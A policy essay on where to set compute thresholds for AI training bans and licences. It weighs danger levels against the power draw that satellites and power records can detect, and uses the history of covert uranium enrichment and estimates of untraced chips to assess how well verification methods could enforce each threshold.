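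The Soviet Union, and then Russia, finished replacing diffusion by the early 1990s. Electricity use had fallen about tenfold while enrichment capacity had risen two- to threefold, so each unit of electricity produced 20 to 30 times as much enrichment as before.

The change mattered even more for countries that wanted only a few bombs. In a 1960 study, Union Carbide, a US government contractor, estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need 4 MW, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for a diffusion plant, and would be "difficult to detect, especially in an industrial country". The study is included in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

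Modern centrifuges need far less than 4 MW. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014) gives a rule of thumb of 5,000 separative work units for one bomb's worth of uranium. At 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, that is 250,000 kilowatt-hours, or an average of 29 kW over a year. This fits the nuclear scholar R. Scott Kemp's description, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), of a plant that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year and run on a single diesel generator.

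By the same arithmetic, diffusion would need an average of only 1.4 MW to enrich enough for one bomb a year. Diffusion plants drew hundreds of megawatts because they were practical only on a very large scale. Centrifuges removed the need for that scale and for most of the electricity. Iran's centrifuge programme, which had help from Pakistan, stayed largely secret until 2002.

### Where the comparison fails

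An operator can multiply a known data centre's output by replacing its chips, without changing the power supply. Soviet engineers did much the same in uranium enrichment when they installed centrifuges in old diffusion halls.

But a bomb needs a more or less fixed amount of uranium, so once centrifuges had cut the electricity needed for enrichment fiftyfold, a state could hide everything it needed to make a bomb. Nobody knows how much training a dangerous model needs, and developers have used efficiency gains to train larger models. The precedent is therefore a good guide to whether someone could secretly train a model that reaches a fixed level of danger, but a poor guide to whether they could secretly compete to build the best model.

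The change in AI is also more gradual. Chips improving 1.4-fold a year would take nearly twelve years to match the fiftyfold gain from centrifuges. Adding threefold yearly gains from algorithms would shorten that to under three years. Verifiers may have some warning, but they would have to watch algorithmic progress closely, and much of it happens inside companies.

Uranium enrichment is easier to detect than AI training because it leaves physical traces. Inspectors can wipe a surface and find enriched particles, as the analysts did with the fur hat. A training run leaves no such residue on the people who worked on it.

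AI chips, however, are harder to make in secret than centrifuges. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. Frontier AI chips depend on a handful of companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. Verifiers can therefore count new AI chips where they are made, but they have no outside supplier to watch when a state builds its own centrifuges.

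## Where should a compute threshold be set if small runs can be hidden?

A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which a rule applies. Some thresholds cap the total operations in a training run, in FLOP, while others cap the speed of a group of chips, in FLOP/s. Whoever sets the threshold has to consider both the danger level, which is the size above which a run could produce a model that does the kind of harm the rule exists to prevent, and the detection level, above which a verifier would probably notice the run.

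### When is observation enough?

Suppose training runs become dangerous at 10^27 FLOP and verifiers can detect runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. Satellite images and power records would reveal every dangerous run, and a threshold anywhere between the two levels would work. Setting it at 10^27 would interfere least with harmless research, while lowering it to 10^26 would leave a margin in case smaller runs are dangerous than expected.

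Now suppose that runs become dangerous at 10^25 FLOP and the detection level is still 10^26. Verifiers could enforce a threshold of 10^26, but developers could legally carry out dangerous runs just below it. A threshold of 10^25 would outlaw those runs, but verifiers would need something other than images and power records to find them. Observation can therefore prevent all dangerous runs only if the detection level is no higher than the danger level.

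Nobody knows the danger level or the detection level exactly, and both are changing. Better algorithms lower the danger level, while more efficient chips raise the detection level in FLOP. At the yearly gains used earlier, threefold for algorithms and 1.4-fold for chips, the ratio of the danger level to the detection level falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. If the danger level were ten times the detection level today, the two would be equal in about 1.6 years.

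The detection level also depends on who is hiding the run. It might be a few megawatts for a private firm whose government checks every unexplained load, but more than 200 MW for a state that refuses inspections.

### Thresholds in megawatts

The conversion used so far also works in reverse:

IT power in MW = threshold / (FLOP/s per MW × utilisation × seconds)

The table applies it to H100s and to chips as efficient as those at Abilene.

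| Threshold | H100s needed for 100 days | H100s, 100 days | H100s, one year | Newer chips, 100 days | Newer chips, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.38 MW | 0.10 MW | 0.23 MW | 0.06 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3.8 MW | 1.0 MW | 2.3 MW | 0.6 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 38 MW | 10 MW | 23 MW | 6.4 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 380 MW | 100 MW | 230 MW | 64 MW |

A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s needs 38 MW, well above the roughly 10 MW below which sites become hard to recognize in satellite images. An evader who used newer chips and took a year would need only 6.4 MW. Taking that long risks producing an outdated model, but the risk would be smaller under an agreement that had stopped everyone else's progress.

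A threshold of 10^27 FLOP is easier to enforce by observation, though perhaps not for long. With the chips that Epoch AI projects for Google's next Omaha building in 2028, a year-long run could reach 10^27 FLOP on about 16 MW. A fixed FLOP threshold therefore becomes harder to enforce this way as chips improve.

Limits on computing speed don't depend on how long the run lasts. On H100s, 10^19 FLOP/s takes about 13 MW and 10^20 takes about 130 MW. Newer chips need less power. At Abilene's efficiency, 10^19 FLOP/s takes about 8 MW.

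### What limits have people proposed?

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds above which four proposed international agreements would ban training runs. The highest is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), sets the limit at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, both set it at 10^27.

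The table adds the main laws. All power figures are for H100s, and those for total training assume 100 days.

| Proposal or law | Effect | Total training | IT power | Speed or size of site | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban | 10^24 FLOP | 0.38 MW | None | – |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | 0.004 MW | 16 H100s | 0.021 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban | 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 MW | None | – |
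| Miotti and colleagues | Ban | 10^27 FLOP | 380 MW | 10^19 FLOP/s | 13 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence | 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 MW | 10^17 FLOP/s | 0.13 MW |
| Aguirre | Ban | 10^27 FLOP | 380 MW | 10^20 FLOP/s | 130 MW |
| Aguirre | Licence | 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 MW | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1.3 MW |
| European Union | Notification and testing | 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 MW | None | – |
| California and New York | Safety disclosures | 10^26 FLOP | 38 MW | None | – |

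Al Ramiah and colleagues are less definite than the table suggests. They mention 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s as examples from regulatory proposals in which exceeding the threshold brings closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, later listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for a ban.

Only the two bans at 10^27 FLOP apply to runs that a verifier could hardly overlook, at least if the run lasts 100 days. Runs at the licensing and monitoring thresholds all draw less than 10 MW, so enforcing those thresholds must depend on more than satellites.

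A limit on computing speed can be stricter than the accompanying limit on total training compute. At Miotti and colleagues' speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, a site would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A verifier who found and stopped every site of 13 MW or more would therefore prevent a 10^27 FLOP run at any single site. Aguirre proposes a speed limit ten times higher for running AI models, which would allow a site to reach the training limit of 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days.

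Scher and colleagues use the same approach at a much smaller scale. They would require any group of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where runs are banned, but only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where runs need approval. Someone could therefore use unmonitored chips for a run that needs approval, but not for one that comes close to the ban.

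### What are thresholds for in current law?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a compute threshold should work as an initial filter. Training compute is easy to measure and tends to rise with a model's abilities, and a developer can estimate it before a run begins. But it is a crude measure of risk, so Heim and Koessler would use it to decide which models regulators should look at, and use tests of the models to decide which safeguards to require.

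The EU's AI Act mostly follows this pattern. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The developer can try to show that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and requires standard safety disclosures, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York amended its own law in March to follow California's closely, and that law takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but their strictest duties also depend on the developer's revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York replaced its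 compute-based definition of large developers with California's, which covers those with revenue above $500 million a year.

These laws can work for training runs too small to detect by observation because they regulate companies that want to sell their models, and a company can't easily hide a model from regulators while offering it to the public. A covert project with no customers wouldn't expose its model this way, and if it also had no revenue, it would be exempt from the strictest duties in both states.

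The penalties also suit companies that operate openly. California caps them at $1 million per violation, and New York at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The H100s for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $900 million, so these fines would be a minor expense for anyone determined to train in secret.

The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. It also covered single data centres capable of 10^20 FLOP/s, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes. A site of that capacity built with H100s would draw 130 MW. But for models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order's threshold was 10^23 operations, which 29 H100s drawing 38 kilowatts could reach in 100 days. Specialised biological models generally need about a hundredth of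 the compute of general-purpose ones, and Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for them, partly because so many people could reach it. If such a model were dangerous, the compute needed to train it would be far below anything a verifier could detect from outside.

### Follow the danger or the detection?

One position is that the threshold should be high enough for verifiers to detect violations. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that countries are much more likely to agree to rules they can reliably verify. A state that follows a rule its rival can secretly break puts itself at a disadvantage, and it may cheat too if it merely suspects the rival of cheating. Wasil and colleagues also warn that measuring energy use may catch only large violations.

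*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers only rules on using thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects. Three thousand H100s running for 100 days draw 4 MW and perform about 10^25 FLOP. An operation of this size is slightly too small for satellite images to detect reliably. The paper's proposed verification system uses those images as a supplement and relies mainly on security features in chips, devices attached to chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

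A threshold set at the power draw where satellite images become useful could miss dangerous runs that draw less. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both models were close to the frontier in 2025. Either could have been trained on H100s in 100 days using less than 2 MW. If models only somewhat better than these are dangerous, a threshold at 10 MW is too high.

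Scher and colleagues therefore want to set the threshold where danger might begin and find other ways to enforce it. They prefer a low threshold because nobody knows how much training is too much, and a mistake could be catastrophic. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. The argument is strong for people who share their view of the risk, but someone who considers catastrophe unlikely will give more weight to the research that a ban at 10^24 FLOP would prevent.

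A ban can reduce violations even if verifiers can't detect them all. Scher guesses that outlawing frontier AI research would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most companies and researchers obey the law and investors would leave. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. A drop that large also seems more plausible for companies than for a secret government programme, whose staff would be following orders.

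Simple arithmetic shows how much a threat of punishment could make up for weak detection. Suppose an evader compares the gain from a finished run with the loss from being caught. The ban deters the evader if

loss / gain > chance of success / chance of being caught

A state with an 80% chance of finishing a hidden 10 MW run would be deterred only if the loss from failure were more than four times the gain from success. For a private firm with an even chance, a loss slightly larger than the gain would be enough. A state hiding a 200 MW run from verifiers who can inspect at short notice, with a 10% chance of success, would be deterred by a loss just over one ninth of the gain.

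If the penalties are severe, this supports setting the threshold below the detection level, particularly for companies. The case is weaker for states, because a government that expects the model to decide its rivalry with another power might see a gain so large that no sanction outweighs it. The formula also holds only if a caught evader gains nothing, but one caught after the run may keep a copy of the model.

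### Using more than one threshold

Most of the proposals would ban training runs above one threshold and require licensing or monitoring above a lower one. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, developers could train models using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP with permission. Inspectors would check that they used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

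A low registration threshold also makes violations easier to prove. A verifier who finds a covert site may not be able to show that anyone used it for training. If the rule requires owners to declare every large group of chips, an undeclared site is a violation whatever the chips were computing.

Registration would burden many organisations, though. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, and many universities and ordinary companies own that many. Heim and Koessler argue that stricter requirements should generally come with higher thresholds, so that they affect fewer organisations. By that reasoning, simple reporting would have the lowest threshold and bans the highest. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues follows the same order but sets both thresholds very low.

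Tiered thresholds reduce the number of innocent sites that a verifier has to investigate. If most owners of small clusters register, the verifier only has to check the few unregistered clusters and the ordinary businesses that resemble them. Tiers don't solve the detection problem, because an evader will ignore the lower threshold too.

### Should the threshold change over time?

Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly review it, using a broad set of tests to choose the new value. The panel would lower the threshold when a model matches the previous best performance with less compute. They also want a large safety margin because current tests are imprecise.

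Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower and to raise a compute threshold over time. It might need to fall because better algorithms make models trained with the same amount of compute more capable each year. But cheaper computing also brings more small developers within its scope, which is a reason to raise it. The threshold could also stay where it is or rise if regulators learn that models above it are less risky than they feared, or if society adapts to those models.

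They also describe a threshold that moves automatically with the frontier, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest run so far (a threshold of about 10^26 FLOP today). This would keep attention on the leading developers, whose runs are also the easiest to see. But a dangerous run could become lawful because someone else had trained a much larger model.

As training runs have grown, existing thresholds have come to cover models well below the frontier. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as frontier models. GPT-6 Astra has since probably used between 9 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is roughly a hundredth of the largest run or less. Heim and Koessler read the EU AI Act as aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which implies that the threshold should rise. If the aim is instead to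 track a fixed level of ability, the threshold should fall.

Lowering the threshold soon makes observation useless. If algorithms continue to improve threefold a year, then within about five years a ban would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP, or 290 H100s running for 100 days, to the equivalent of one H100 running for 100 days. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to eventually become dangerous at this rate. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

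They propose restricting research into better algorithms, so that the compute needed to train a dangerous model doesn't fall. Such a restriction would also be hard to verify. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, which found that developers had worked out about half of them on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. But some of the most important ideas work differently at larger scale, so researchers need bigger experiments to test them, and those are easier to detect.

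*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, RAND, 2026) models the same problem in terms of cost. Once a leading developer has shown that a capability is possible, others can reproduce it more and more cheaply. In the model, an actor tries to acquire the capability when its value to that actor exceeds the cost. As the cost falls, more actors try to acquire it than the controls can safely allow. This suggests that a threshold mainly delays the spread of a capability, and that its value depends on how governments use the delay.

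### Why does chip accounting depend less on the size of the site?

Chip accounting tracks AI chips from the factory to their owner and location, so that someone notices if any go missing. It doesn't depend on seeing cooling equipment or power lines, so unlike satellite imagery, it doesn't stop working below a certain power draw.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which verifiers would record each chip as it left the factory and follow it through testing and packaging until workers installed it in a monitored facility. The agreement would forbid almost all transfers elsewhere, and production would stop at any factory that verifiers couldn't track. Because so few companies can make advanced chips, governments could halt all production if the tracking failed.

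They conclude that the method works for new chips at any threshold, although a lower threshold makes theft in transit easier because fewer stolen chips would be enough. A much lower threshold might also allow someone to build a secret factory for simpler chips. Such a factory would still be larger than the data centre it supplied, so as the threshold fell, verifiers would lose the ability to find covert data centres before they lost the ability to find covert factories.

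The method is much weaker for chips that already exist. Epoch AI had not yet traced 4.5 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and about a million may stay untraced. It attributed 1.12 million of the 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Even for the traced chips, a verifier can't work out where they are just from knowing who owns them.

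The threshold matters a great deal here because, to rule out a covert run, a verifier has to account for enough chips that the remainder couldn't complete it. The table's figures are based on a 100-day run, with every chip counted as an H100.

| Threshold | Chips needed | Share of all chips to account for | Simultaneous runs possible with a million untraced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 99.9986% | About 3,500 |
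| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 99.986% | About 350 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 99.86% | About 35 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 98.6% | 3 |

Tracing currently covers about 78% of the chips. Reaching 98.6% looks achievable if the main owners cooperate and inspectors can count their chips. Reaching 99.9986% would require losing track of no more than 290 chips out of twenty million, which even honest owners might not manage because they scrap and resell hardware. Chip accounting could therefore support a ban with a threshold of 10^27 FLOP fairly well, but at 10^24 it would mainly help stop the untracked stock from growing.

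That stock would remain a problem for years. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total, so old chips would matter even if new ones soon provide most of the world's computing power. This is right if danger begins at a fixed level, though old chips would matter less to someone trying to match a still-advancing frontier.

Scher and colleagues don't expect voluntary declarations to be enough, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They want intelligence agencies and police to search for existing chips when the agreement begins. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that locating a very large share of chips at the start would leave an evader few to set aside. This argument holds for a run that needs 290,000 chips, but it is much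 weaker for one that needs 290, because the chips that weren't found could be enough.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, because a chip's recorded owner may no longer have it. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Chinese developers have tried to make up for US export controls by smuggling chips, using foreign hardware remotely and producing chips at home. Remote users never possess the chips, so a register of owners wouldn't identify them, and cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and what they run. Chips made domestically would enter the register only if the country let verifiers into its factories.

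The verifier also needs to know what the registered chips at declared sites are doing, and a site-wide power meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated might miss a small run. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a lower threshold to cause less trouble at declared sites than in the search for covert ones, because inspectors could monitor each chip separately and cut off the power if they remained unsure. Enforcement would become more expensive as the threshold fell, but inspectors wouldn't have to spot a small run in the readings for a whole site.

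Most of these plans exclude consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out gaming cards and ordinary processors, and say that more study is needed on whether these could be used to break an agreement. A gaming card such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 is roughly a sixth as fast as an H100, so about 1,700 of them would match the 290 H100s needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The real number would be higher because gaming cards have smaller memories and slower connections. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 1.7 million cards, which would be very difficult to buy, house and connect unnoticed. Millions of people own such cards, so a register that included them would have to cover private homes.
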